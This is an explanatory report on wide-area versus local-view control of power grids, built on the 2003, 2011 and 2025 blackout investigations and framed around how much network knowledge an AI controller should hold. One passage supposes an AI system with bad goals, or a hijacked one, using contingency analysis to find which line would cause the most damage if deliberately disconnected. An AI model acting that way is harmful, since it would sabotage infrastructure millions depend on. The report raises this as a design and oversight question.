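# Wide-Area Situational Awareness and Local-View Control in AI for Power Grids and Other Infrastructure

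## Who sees what when a power grid is run

Wide-area situational awareness is knowing the current state of a whole interconnected power grid, including neighbouring systems, well enough to predict the effects of the next failure. Local-view control is control by a device or program that uses only its own measurements, or those plus messages from its neighbours. Every large grid depends on both. Devices in substations and power plants act on local readings within a fraction of a second. Operators in control rooms use a model of a whole region to arrange generation over minutes and hours so that the next failure does little harm. A utility that gives an AI system part of this work has to decide how much of the regional model to give it.

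### Power flow, frequency and voltage

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how North America's power system works. The continent has three separate grids, or interconnections, linked by only a few small direct-current ties. Within each, generators must produce electricity at the instant customers use it. The power flows over every available path from generator to customer, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). Operators have no cheap way to send power down a chosen line, so they steer it mostly by raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others, which changes the flow on many lines at once. When a line goes out of service, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines, whoever owns them.

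Heat limits how much current each line can carry, because current warms the conductor, which stretches and sags towards the trees below. Frequency, nominally 60 cycles a second in North America, rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds generation. Because all the generators in an interconnection normally turn in step, measuring the frequency at a single substation is enough to tell whether generation matches demand across the entire interconnection.

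Voltage is more local and depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing net work. Motors, transformers and air conditioners need reactive power for their magnetic fields. Injecting it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded lines consume a lot of it, so at busy times it travels only short distances and has to come from generators or capacitors close to the demand. If the supply falls short, voltage sags and, in extreme cases, collapses.

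### Layers of control, from the substation to the region

Protective relays have the narrowest view and act fastest. A relay disconnects a line or generator when its own readings cross a threshold. The most common type on transmission lines, the impedance relay, measures voltage V and current I at one end of the line and computes the apparent impedance, Z = V/I. A short circuit drives the current up and the voltage down, so Z drops. Engineers set three zones for each relay. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips with no delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and waits longer, as a backup in case a relay elsewhere fails. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, relays can trip less than 0.1 second after a fault, too fast for anyone to consult a control room.

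To act that fast, the relay relies only on voltage and current. A very heavy load combined with depressed voltage produces the same low impedance as a distant short circuit, and in 2003 zone 3 relays, working as designed, disconnected overloaded lines that had no fault on them.

Most generators also have automatic voltage regulators, which measure the generator's voltage and adjust its reactive output to hold a scheduled level, typically within a second or so. A regulator controls only its own machine, and once that machine reaches its reactive limit, further support has to come from elsewhere nearby. Under-frequency relays are another local safeguard. When frequency falls too far, they cut off blocks of customers to prevent a total collapse. They work reasonably well on a local reading because frequency reflects conditions across the whole system.

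Control areas come next in breadth. A control area is a region whose operator balances generation and demand in real time, and North America had about 140 of them in 2004. The operator, which current standards call a balancing authority, uses the area control error, which is the gap between actual and scheduled power exchange with neighbouring areas, corrected for any departure of frequency from its target. If an area has agreed to import 500 megawatts but is importing 560, and the frequency is exactly on its 60-hertz target, the error is 60 megawatts, and the area's computers raise the output of its own generators by that amount. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards, and its *Balancing Authority Control* classes it as a severe violation to collect the data for this calculation less often than every six seconds.

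To balance its area, an operator needs only tie-line meter readings and a frequency reading, not a model of the lines inside or outside the area. But the operator must also keep the area safe against the loss of any one component, and this requires a network map. The map is a model of how lines, generators and loads connect, with their limits and present state. To keep the area safe, the operator can redirect generation and, in an emergency, disconnect customers.

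Reliability coordinators have the broadest view. Each one watches one or more control areas and can direct them in an emergency. There were 18 in 2004, and the largest by number of control areas, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), covered 37 across more than a million square miles. OpenEI's *Definition* of "Wide Area", taken from NERC's glossary, sets the scope of this view as the coordinator's entire area plus critical flow and status information from adjacent areas, as determined by detailed system studies. The rules therefore do not require even a reliability coordinator to see a whole interconnection.

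A coordinator's tools are slower than a relay or a generator control. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017) requires coordinators to protect their areas "via direct actions or by issuing Operating Instructions", which go to the companies that run the lines, generators and distribution networks. Coordinators with similar monitoring duties have also had different powers to act. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that MISO had less authority over its members than PJM, a neighboring coordinator, had over its own, and that this arguably made MISO's daily work harder.

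### How a control room builds its picture

Running a grid starts with telemetry. Remote terminal units in substations and power plants record whether each breaker is open or closed, the voltage on a line, and the real and reactive power a generator is producing. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system polls these units at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes and carries commands to open or close breakers. Control centres share some of this data with each other every 2 to 4 seconds.

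Next, software converts the breaker and switch readings into an up-to-date map of the network, or topology, which the Task Force calls "the road map of the grid". The map includes what is connected to what, and the size and electrical characteristics of each connection.

The third step is state estimation. Meters cover only a subset of the equipment, and some of them are wrong or late, so the raw numbers rarely agree with each other. A state estimator is software that fits them to the network map to compute voltages and flows throughout the system. The usual method is weighted least squares. Let x stand for the unknown state, the size and timing (phase angle) of the voltage at every connection point. For each measurement z_i, the network map gives the value h_i(x) that the meter ought to show if the state were x. The software looks for the x that minimises

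Σ_i [ (z_i − h_i(x)) / σ_i ]²

where σ_i is the meter's expected error, so that precise meters count for more. With more measurements than unknowns, the fit can fill in values that no one measured and expose a faulty meter. It also depends entirely on the map. If the map includes a line that has in fact tripped, the measured flows contradict the modelled ones, and the calculation may fail to settle on an answer or may return one with a large error.

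Contingency analysis takes the estimated state and simulates the loss of each component in turn. To estimate the effect on line loadings quickly, engineers use a factor that gives the share of a lost line's power that would shift to another line. Suppose line A carries 700 megawatts and has an emergency limit of 1,000, line B carries 800, and the factor from B to A is 0.4. Both lines appear to be well within their limits, but if B trips, A will carry about 700 + 0.4 × 800 = 1,020 megawatts, which is over its limit. With a factor of 0.2, A would carry only 860, but its meter would read 700 before the trip in either case. The factor depends on the impedance and status of lines all over the network, which only the network map supplies. In 2004 the model that computed such factors for the Eastern Interconnection contained over 40,000 substation connection points, 55,000 lines and transformers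 and 6,000 generators. Full contingency analysis also calculates voltages.

Operators use the analysis to meet the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component with everything else still within emergency ratings and stability limits. After a loss, operators must prepare for the next worst possible loss, and the rules in force in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes to get the grid into a state that could withstand it. A few places, such as dense cities, prepare for two simultaneous losses.

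Control rooms used to differ considerably in how often they made these checks. In 2003, MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes, while some control areas had none and many did not use real-time contingency analysis. NERC later set a minimum frequency. Its *Reliability Coordinator Operational Analyses and Real-time Assessments* (2020), a draft revision of an existing standard, has coordinators ensure that present and potential conditions are assessed at least once every 30 minutes, and NERC guidance on earlier versions gives the same interval for transmission operators, the companies that run the lines. In an order on two related standards, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) recorded NERC's explanation that the rules on real-time tools came from recommendations made after the 2003 blackout and a 2011 outage in Arizona and Southern California.

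Operators can also lose the full picture of the grid. In 2021, FERC and NERC staff reported on how nine coordinators and transmission operators carry out assessments after losing data or tools, or after either degrades. In its slides on that review, ReliabilityFirst (2023), a regional body that works under NERC, names the loss of situational awareness as the risk. The slides list the questions staff asked in the control rooms, including how operators measure confidence in their tools, what their backup plans are and how they practice using them. The same questions would need answers for any AI system that depends on the full picture.

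A phasor measurement unit (PMU) reports voltage and current up to 120 times a second, with precise time stamps that usually come from GPS, while SCADA typically delivers a value every 2 to 4 seconds. The time stamps make it possible to compare the phase angle of the voltage at two distant points, that is, how far one wave runs ahead of the other. The power flowing between the points depends on this difference. On a simple line with reactance X and voltages V₁ and V₂ at its ends, the power transferred is approximately (V₁V₂/X) · sin(θ₁ − θ₂). A widening angle between two regions is a sign of growing stress on the paths between them. An operator with PMUs can watch the angle directly and follow swings that come and go between two SCADA scans.

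Phasor measurement units (PMUs) fit a smooth sine wave to what they measure, so their readings are least reliable during faults and sharp voltage sags, when the wave is distorted. Operators also still need the map of the grid to tell which line's loss would be dangerous, because a growing phase angle difference alone does not identify it.

### Observation, map and authority

Writers on AI safety use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. The phrase is used below only in its power-grid sense.

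What an AI system observes, what network map it holds, and what it has the authority to change are separate questions, though people tend to merge them when they argue about how much the system should know about a grid. A relay, for example, observes one line and holds no map, yet it is authorized to disconnect a major transmission line without anyone's approval. Contingency analysis software holds a map of a whole region but has no authority to change anything; it gives operators a list of problems. A coordinator has the map and considerable authority, which it exercises largely by instructing other people.

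A learned system can hold its map of the grid as data or in its trained weights. An operator can withhold the data, which may be a file or a live model that the system queries. But withholding it does not necessarily remove the map, because a controller trained on thousands of simulated hours of one particular grid may have learned how that grid responds to its actions. It will keep that knowledge even if it receives only local readings in service. Relays already have a crude version of this, since an engineer who sets zone 1 at 80% of the line builds the line's impedance into the setting.

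One proposal for making AI safer in infrastructure is to let each system observe only its own area and exchange a few messages with neighbouring systems, so that it never holds a model of the full network. Two engineering methods offer some support for this idea. Distributed optimal power flow lets several regions jointly find a low-cost dispatch while each keeps its own part of the network model, and federated learning trains a shared model while each owner keeps its raw data.

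The best reason for the proposal is that contingency analysis, which finds the most dangerous loss so that operators can prepare for it, also identifies the line that would cause the most damage if someone disconnected it on purpose. An AI system with bad goals, or an intruder who has taken control of one, would do far more harm with that information than without it. Operators can quickly revoke a system's permissions, but that doesn't remove copies of the grid map that have already been made.

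The N-1 rule is an argument against this proposal, because whether a grid can survive its next failure depends on the whole network. In the example above, no reading on line A could have settled that question. A system that adjusts generation or switches lines without the map may relieve its own area and leave the region one failure from a cascade, with no ill intent. Denying the map also does not limit what the system is authorized to do, and a system with wide authority and a narrow view can do damage it cannot foresee. The case for the proposal therefore depends on whether informed sabotage is a larger danger in practice than uninformed error, and on whether tight limits on authority would contain the sabotage with less harm to reliability.

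## The investigation of the 2003 Northeast blackout

The blackout of August 14, 2003 hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The next day the two governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Its investigators used telephone recordings, relay data and simulations to reconstruct the afternoon's events in enough detail to show who knew what, minute by minute.

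The investigators found that at 15:05, an hour before the cascade began, the system could still survive any one of more than 800 single failures. One of these was the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line near Cleveland, which tripped seconds later. The finding rules out heavy power transfers, low voltages earlier in the day and the generators already out of service as direct causes of the blackout. The grid therefore met the N-1 rule until Harding-Chamberlin tripped. After that it no longer met the rule, but the operators responsible for it did not know that anything had changed.

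### What each control room knew

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron, and MISO was its reliability coordinator. MISO lost its view of the grid before FirstEnergy did. At about 12:15 its state estimator returned a solution with a large error, because a line in Indiana had gone out of service but the network map still showed it in service. The line's status did not yet feed into the estimator automatically. An analyst corrected it by hand and had good results by 13:07. While troubleshooting, though, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

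MISO's staff found the mistake at about 14:40, but the estimator still would not solve. Its model did not include the loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio, which had hit a tree and tripped at 14:02. MISO did not monitor the line, which belonged to Dayton Power and Light and was in the territory of the neighbouring coordinator, PJM. Dayton had not promptly posted the outage to the industry's shared database. At 15:09 a MISO engineer suspected this line, but an operator wrongly told him it was in service. MISO checked with PJM at about 15:30, got a solution at 15:41 and had the estimator back in automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. The loss of Stuart-Atlanta mattered only because it disabled MISO's software; in the investigators' simulations, it had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's system.

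Just after 14:14, the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. The system was not set up to report that the alarms had failed. At 14:41 the server running the program went down, and the program moved, still stalled, to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds, sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Automatic pages alerted the computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the operators, and the alarms remained frozen.

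The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. According to NERC's final report on the blackout, published in July 2004, they went more than 90 minutes without a new alarm, when scores of routine ones would normally have printed. The rest of the system was still collecting valid readings and sending them to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility. NERC concluded that if the operators had known the alarms had failed, they could have found the Harding-Chamberlin outage on their existing displays. FirstEnergy also had its own state estimator and contingency analysis. The automatic version of the analysis had been troublesome since 1995, so staff were supposed to run it by hand when they had doubts. They had none that afternoon until it was too late, and nobody consulted it.

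Three 345-kilovolt lines, the main routes for power into the Cleveland area, then tripped within 36 minutes. Each one touched a tree that had grown too close to it.

| Line | Tripped | Loading at the time | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% of emergency rating | MISO found the trip in its records that evening. FirstEnergy says it noticed after 15:36, but its logs and recordings do not bear this out. |
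| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32 | 88% of emergency rating | MISO received an overload alarm for another line and phoned FirstEnergy at 15:36, at first unaware that Hanna-Juniper had gone. |
| Star-South Canton | 15:41 | 93% of emergency rating | AEP, which owned one end, told FirstEnergy at 15:45. |

After the first trip, losing Hanna-Juniper would have pushed a fourth line, Star-Juniper, past its emergency rating, which is the kind of risk contingency analysis is meant to detect. MISO also had a simpler tool that monitored selected groups of lines, but it took its outage data from the shared database, which companies did not have to update in real time. The tool's model therefore still had Harding-Chamberlin in service, and it gave no warning. NERC concluded that with correct data the tool would have flagged the danger as early as 15:10, 22 minutes before Hanna-Juniper tripped.

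The Task Force also reported that MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's system, and that MISO's operators discussed these with PJM. This is hard to reconcile with MISO's state estimator not solving at the time. If this account is correct, MISO had some warning, but the list of violations was too long to be much use.

### Warnings that nobody put together

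FirstEnergy's operators did hear from others that something was wrong. The Star-South Canton line briefly tripped and reconnected at 14:27, and AEP phoned about it at 14:32, but FirstEnergy had seen no sign of the trip. AEP called again at 15:19 and said its equipment at the substation had confirmed the trip. FirstEnergy's operator replied that without an alarm he saw no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its own records as a fluke.

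From 15:35 the calls came faster. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant, on Lake Erie, phoned three times in about ten minutes to report voltage spikes. On the second call he said, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." The Mansfield power plant reported trouble with its generator. FirstEnergy's control centre in Pennsylvania called to say that fault recorders had gone off around Erie. A tree-trimming crew had seen the Hanna-Juniper line hit a tree but reported the wrong line, which the operators could see was still carrying power.

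Each caller knew only part of what was happening. To see that the reports had a common cause, someone had to place them on a map of the network and work out which lines must have gone out of service. FirstEnergy had no map board on its control room wall, its operators kept separate handwritten logs, and the operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for transmission. At about 15:35 the operators began to believe there was a problem, but they thought it was on someone else's system. As late as 15:56 one of them said, "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

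The neighbours' views were also incomplete. AEP and PJM saw the overload on Star-South Canton and at 15:35 began to arrange 350 megawatts of relief, using a procedure that cuts scheduled power sales to reduce the load on a line. They did not know that Hanna-Juniper had tripped three minutes earlier, and their contingency analysis had covered too few of FirstEnergy's lines for them to foresee the effect of losing it. Requests were usually for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the staff paused to ask why this one was so large, and Star-South Canton tripped while they were talking. The cut would have achieved little anyway, because the line was mostly carrying power for local customers, which the procedure could not remove.

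Even when two control rooms looked at the same line, they could disagree about whether it was overloaded. At 15:56 PJM told FirstEnergy that the Sammis-Star line was over its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm it. FirstEnergy used an emergency limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure that combines real and reactive power) for that line, while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076, so they would treat a flow between the two limits as an emergency when FirstEnergy would not.

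### Cutting off customers near Cleveland and Akron

By about 15:46, when FirstEnergy, MISO and their neighbours had begun to understand that FirstEnergy's system was in danger, the only remedy left was to disconnect customers. The Task Force put the necessary cut at 1,500 megawatts or more around Cleveland and Akron, about 22% of that area's demand that day.

Operators would have needed to cut less load if they had acted earlier. The investigators simulated a cut of 500 megawatts before Star-South Canton tripped for good at 15:41. It raised the voltage at the Star substation from 91.7% to 95.6% of its nominal level and lowered the line's loading from 91% to 87% of its emergency rating. Another 500 megawatts brought these to 96.6% and 81%. The line was already touching a tree and might have tripped anyway, but the simulations indicate that the cut would have saved the next important line,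 Sammis-Star. Once Star-South Canton and several smaller lines had tripped, a cut of 1,500 megawatts was needed to raise the voltage at Star from 90.8% to 95.9% and lower the loading on Sammis-Star from 120% of its rating to 101%.

The Task Force gave two deadlines for cutting load. It warned that by 15:46 even a large cut might have come too late, but it also concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts at any time before the Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. The later deadline comes from simulated power flows, which don't account for how long the cut would take. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control and had to send staff out to disconnect the rest, which probably explains the earlier deadline.

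FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to disconnect customers, but nobody gave the order. The operators had never been through a major disturbance and had no simulator training for one. Their emergency plans mainly covered generation shortages, but this emergency involved overloaded lines. FirstEnergy also had no automatic scheme that would have disconnected customers without the operators.

### How the relays spread the failure

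With the three main lines out of service, power for Cleveland and Akron shifted to the smaller 138-kilovolt lines. Beginning at 15:39, sixteen of these failed, many after overheating and sagging into something below, and customers using about 600 megawatts lost power. One of the last to fail, Dale-West Canton, had run at 160% to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes when it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55, two seconds before Sammis-Star tripped.

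The Sammis-Star line tripped without touching anything. Its very heavy current and low voltage made its zone 3 relay respond as it would to a distant short circuit. The trip cut the 345-kilovolt path from eastern Ohio into northern Ohio.

In the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines in Ohio and Michigan tripped in the same way. Some had zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach far beyond the end of the line and trip with no deliberate delay. When the last direct route into Detroit and Cleveland disconnected at 16:10:38, the power for those cities shifted to the long way around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 megawatts and within two seconds reversed to 2,100 megawatts. Generators fell out of step with each other, and lines tripped across the region. By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating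 units at 265 power plants.

Although these relays worked as designed, the investigators concluded that they greatly widened the blackout by disconnecting lines that could have kept running for a while. An overloaded line may take 20 or 30 minutes to heat up and sag into something, as Dale-West Canton did. The investigators thought that without the fast trips the system would probably have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour, perhaps long enough for someone to recognise the problem and cut load. They called this only a possibility, because no model can predict when a particular line will sag into a tree.

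Relays also helped to stop the cascade. Northwestern Ontario separated from the rest of the province and kept its power from Manitoba and Minnesota. The long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped early in the power swing, which shielded most of PJM's territory. But their tripping also left the Northeast short of generation and stranded about 3,700 megawatts that had been flowing there on the Pennsylvania side. Each relay on those lines responded to the voltage and current at its own end, without accounting for the effects on either region.

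Automatic load shedding also had mixed results. Under-frequency relays disconnected 10,648 megawatts of customer load in New York and 7,800 in Ontario, among other places. Where enough generation remained, as in most of New England, the surviving parts of the grid stabilized and kept running. In Cleveland the relays cut about 1,750 megawatts, which was not enough. Many generators made the shortage worse by disconnecting before load shedding could restore the balance, because nobody had coordinated their protection settings with those for load shedding. Some generators' relays tripped when voltage fell to 90% of normal, although the Task Force saw no good reason to set the threshold above 80%.

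A scheme in New Brunswick shows how a local signal can mislead. It was designed to shut down some generators if the line connecting the province to New England failed. On August 14 the line stayed in service, but the power surge triggered the scheme, which removed 380 megawatts of generation.

Under-voltage load shedding is a different kind of local protection. It disconnects blocks of customers in a city when the voltage there falls to a set level, typically 89% to 92% of normal, and stays there for several seconds. It works without a control room or information about which lines have tripped. It was optional in 2003, and the Cleveland-Akron area had none. The Task Force thought that such a scheme might have prevented the blackout if it had cut 1,500 megawatts before Sammis-Star tripped. Its modelling only partly supports this. The simulations indicate that under-voltage relays in northeast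 Ohio might have operated at or before 16:09, possibly as late as three minutes after Sammis-Star tripped. By then the cascade had begun, though the relays might still have limited it.

### The four groups of causes

The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups, two of which concern visibility. First, FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council, ECAR, did not understand the weaknesses of FirstEnergy's system. Second, FirstEnergy had poor situational awareness on the day of the blackout. Third, it failed to keep trees clear of its lines. Fourth, the reliability coordinators, MISO and PJM, failed to provide effective help in real time.

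Investigators identified the first group of causes after the interim report. FirstEnergy had not studied what would happen if it lost several components, and it set its voltage limits too low. The biggest known danger was the loss of the Perry nuclear plant. Simulations showed that if Perry had tripped after the smaller Eastlake 5 unit tripped at 13:31, but before any lines failed, only 150 megawatts of extra demand around Cleveland could have caused a voltage collapse. Four or five capacitor banks, which support voltage, were out of service for inspection that hot afternoon. FirstEnergy had never listed them as critical, so nobody outside the company knew they were out.

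FirstEnergy accepted any voltage above 90% of nominal on its main lines, while the investigators thought the minimum for the area should have been 95%. Even a perfect live display using FirstEnergy's limit would have shown the 91.7% that the investigators calculated for the Star substation as acceptable. Wide-area situational awareness requires correct limits as well as current readings, and setting those limits requires studies done months in advance.

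Three months later, NERC reported three groups of causes: FirstEnergy's lack of awareness, inadequate tree clearance around its lines, and poor support from the coordinators. It classed the voltage problem as a serious deficiency but not a cause, since voltage collapse did not start the blackout. It also held that each cause was necessary, so removing any one could have prevented the blackout. By that test, the trees were as much a cause as the operators' lack of awareness. NERC considered it extremely unlikely that three properly cleared lines would trip within about half an hour in calm weather. Had the lines been clear, FirstEnergy probably would have avoided the blackout even if it had gone the whole afternoon without alarms. But the operators' lack of awareness and the weak voltage would still have been there when the next failure occurred.

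The simulations are good evidence of what would have happened to the lines if someone had cut load, but they cannot show that operators with a working display would have cut it. FirstEnergy's operators were not trained to cut load quickly and, for most customers, lacked the switches to do it.

### Which recommendations on real-time tools took effect

In February 2004 NERC gave its operating committee a year to report on the tools that operators need. The Task Force supported this and also asked for guidance on wide-area displays, minimum requirements backed by regulators, and yearly independent testing and certification of control room software. It wanted companies to share news of unplanned outages within about 15 minutes, since operators in the Eastern Interconnection had no consistent way to see the state of the grid beyond their own areas.

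By the time the Task Force reported, MISO had put into full operation the state estimator and contingency analysis that it had still regarded as under development the previous August. NERC was drafting a rule, due that summer, on regular updates to the shared outage database. The requirement that operators assess the grid at least every 30 minutes came later. It is narrower than the Task Force's proposal because it does not require an outside body to certify the software they use.

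Monitoring neighbouring systems proved harder. *A Graph Theoretic Approach to Power System Vulnerability Identification* (2020) recounts that FERC found, after the 2011 blackout in the Southwest, that the transmission operators involved typically monitored only one bus, or connection point, outside their own systems. One obstacle is computing time, because including every critical facility in neighbouring systems means simulating many more contingencies. This trade-off between coverage and speed is real, though it also supports the paper's case for its own faster method.

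### What a local-view controller would have escaped

For nearly two hours before the cascade, FirstEnergy's operators had no working alarms to alert them to problems in the region they controlled. Several things went wrong that afternoon, and a controller designed to work from local readings would have been exposed to only some of them. The blackout therefore does not by itself show that an AI system without a view of the whole network would fail in the same way.

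A controller at the Star substation, reading its own voltages and currents, would not have depended on FirstEnergy's alarm servers or MISO's estimator. An AI system with the full network map would have depended on similar data feeds and might have inherited their errors. MISO's staff could at least notice that their estimator had failed, because it did not solve. The simpler tool still had the Harding-Chamberlin line in its model and kept giving results that looked normal. An AI system that relied on a map with the same error could have acted on it with confidence.

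A local-view controller, however, is designed to work without the missing data. The investigators' simulations show that after the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped, no 345- or 138-kilovolt line exceeded its normal rating until the Hanna-Juniper line tripped 27 minutes later. Throughout that time, the system was one failure away from an emergency overload, but the readings at any single substation would have looked acceptable. A controller limited to those readings would have had no reason to act.

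Messages from neighbours would have helped a little. AEP's equipment recorded the trip at 14:27, and a program that received the message would not have had to dismiss it because its own screen showed no alarm. But messages alone were not enough in 2003, when many were passed by telephone. Working out from the Harding-Chamberlin outage that Star-Juniper would overload if Hanna-Juniper tripped requires combining the readings with the network's impedances. One computer with a map of the whole network could do this, or several that each hold part of it.

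Missing procedures would have hurt either wide-area or local control. MISO and PJM had no agreed way to deal with a violation that one of them saw in the other's area, and a better model would not have given them one. Local controllers need procedures even earlier, because they cannot work out a common plan during a disturbance unless someone has designed them to. The generators that disconnected before load shedding could save them did so under local control settings that nobody had coordinated. Coordinating those settings takes a study of the whole network, so the engineers who choose them need a wide-area view even if the devices never have one.

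The question of who had authority to act fits the argument about AI less neatly than the rest of the story. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners, so MISO lacked the formal authority a coordinator was supposed to have, although the Task Force held that it should have issued orders anyway. AEP and PJM knew more about the overload on Star-South Canton than FirstEnergy did, but the remedy was to disconnect FirstEnergy's customers, and more information would not have given MISO, AEP or PJM the power to do that.

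Under-voltage load shedding has the power to act but almost no view of the wider grid, and it is the automatic measure that the investigators most wished Cleveland had had. Zone 3 relays have the same combination, and they spread the blackout. The two differ in how well the local reading identifies the right action. When voltage sags in a crowded city that is short of reactive power, reducing demand there helps, whichever distant line has tripped. Low impedance on a line can mean a short circuit, which calls for disconnecting the line, or an overload, when disconnecting it may be the worst thing to do. An AI controller with only local readings is a reasonable choice for jobs like load shedding, but for jobs like that of the zone 3 relays it needs either more information or less authority.

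## Later blackouts and the record of wide-area monitoring

The 2003 blackout began with line failures that the responsible operators did not know about, and the 2011 outage in the US Southwest followed much the same course. In the 2025 blackouts in Spain and Portugal and in North Macedonia, voltage instead rose too high, and local protection disconnected generators or transformers. In Spain the collapse took less than half a minute from the first large disconnection, too fast for control-room operators to stop it. Chile's 2025 blackout started with the protection and control equipment of a single line, and the main transmission company's control centre lost its power supply afterwards. Poor wide-area awareness is therefore a common cause of large blackouts, but it does not explain all of them.

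### The US Southwest, September 8, 2011

The *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012) describes an 11-minute disturbance that left about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California without power. It started when a single 500-kilovolt line developed a fault during maintenance and tripped. Mirheydar (2012) explained for FERC in *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout* that the line's power shifted to the lower-voltage systems beneath it, which overloaded, and voltages dropped. More lines and generators then tripped.

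The Hassayampa-North Gila line is part of a corridor that carries power west from Arizona to San Diego. According to Power Magazine, it had tripped several times before, most recently on July 7, 2011, without causing a cascade. The September trip caused one because the rest of the network was in a different state. An operator looking only at that line could not have seen the difference.

The investigators concluded that the grid was not meeting the N-1 rule that afternoon because of "inadequate planning and a lack of observability and awareness of system operating conditions", as quoted by Utility Dive. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012), companies had not updated their neighbours' networks in the models they used to plan the next day, and they lacked a real-time view of those networks.

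Local devices completed the blackout. Automatic schemes disconnected customers across Southern California and Baja California as the overloads spread. By then all the power for San Diego and parts of Arizona and Mexico was flowing through one corridor, past the San Onofre nuclear plant. A scheme there responded to the heavy loading by separating the grids on either side, which blacked out San Diego and Baja California. Like the zone 3 relays of 2003, the scheme acted on an accurate reading that did not show how many customers depended on the connection.

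Eleven minutes is very little time for several companies to diagnose a cascade and agree on a response, so better displays might not have helped much once it had begun. A wider view would have been most useful the day before and that morning, when operators could still have changed generation so that the grid would survive the loss of the line. Consistent with this, the investigators recommended that companies' planning account for facilities outside their own systems and for the effect of lines under 100 kilovolts, which carried much of the diverted power. They made 27 recommendations in all, according to *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* by WECC, the body responsible for reliability in the western grid.

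### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025: oscillations and their side effects

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts from operators, coordination centres and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) records that the panel's two leaders came from operators the blackout had not affected. In its final report, published in March 2026, the panel found no single cause and called the event the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

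What made it new was that voltage rose out of control, whereas grid defences had mostly been designed for shortages of generation. Lines consume reactive power when they are heavily loaded, but a long high-voltage line also produces it, because it behaves like a capacitor. Its net output is roughly

Q ≈ B·V² − X·I²

where V is the voltage, I the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. A lightly loaded line therefore pushes voltage up, and a heavily loaded one pulls it down.

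The first problem the operators noticed was oscillation. Groups of generators can swing against each other a few times every ten seconds, sending power back and forth through the lines that connect them. The damping ratio measures how quickly the swings die away. At 5%, each swing is about a quarter smaller than the one before. At zero the swings continue indefinitely, and below zero they grow.

Two large oscillations appeared that day. From about 12:03 the grid oscillated at 0.63 cycles a second, mainly within Iberia, which the panel traced to a power converter in southern Spain. From about 12:19 the whole peninsula swung against the rest of the continent at 0.2 cycles a second, a pattern European engineers already knew well. Operators cut exports to France, reconnected lines inside Spain, and changed the control mode of the direct-current link to France.

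These steps worked. In *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) estimate from PMU data recorded during the event that damping rose from near zero to about 6% for the faster oscillation and about 4% for the slower one.

The steps operators took to damp the oscillations also raised the voltage. They had switched in 11 lines, each of which added reactive power, and smaller exports left the existing lines more lightly loaded. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage dipped during the oscillations. ENTSO-E's press briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) estimates that only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. It also notes that the French and Spanish operators had followed an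 agreed protocol and that voltage was still within its permitted range.

The operators who made these changes could see a wide area, including flows across the border, and used that view to solve the immediate problem. They had much less information about how close their solution was bringing the grid to a different limit.

### Generators that disconnected on their own readings

Most large wind and solar plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the real power they produced, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at the typical setting of 0.98 a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of real power. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48 these plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, so the grid lost about 100 megavolt-amperes of reactive power absorption while voltage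 was already rising.

Smaller units added to the problem. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, 208 megawatts of distributed wind and solar generation quickly ramped down or disconnected for unknown reasons. Local distribution networks also drew 317 megawatts more from the main grid, partly because rooftop solar inverters were tripping on high voltage. With more power going to these networks, some transmission lines carried less, and the voltage rose again.

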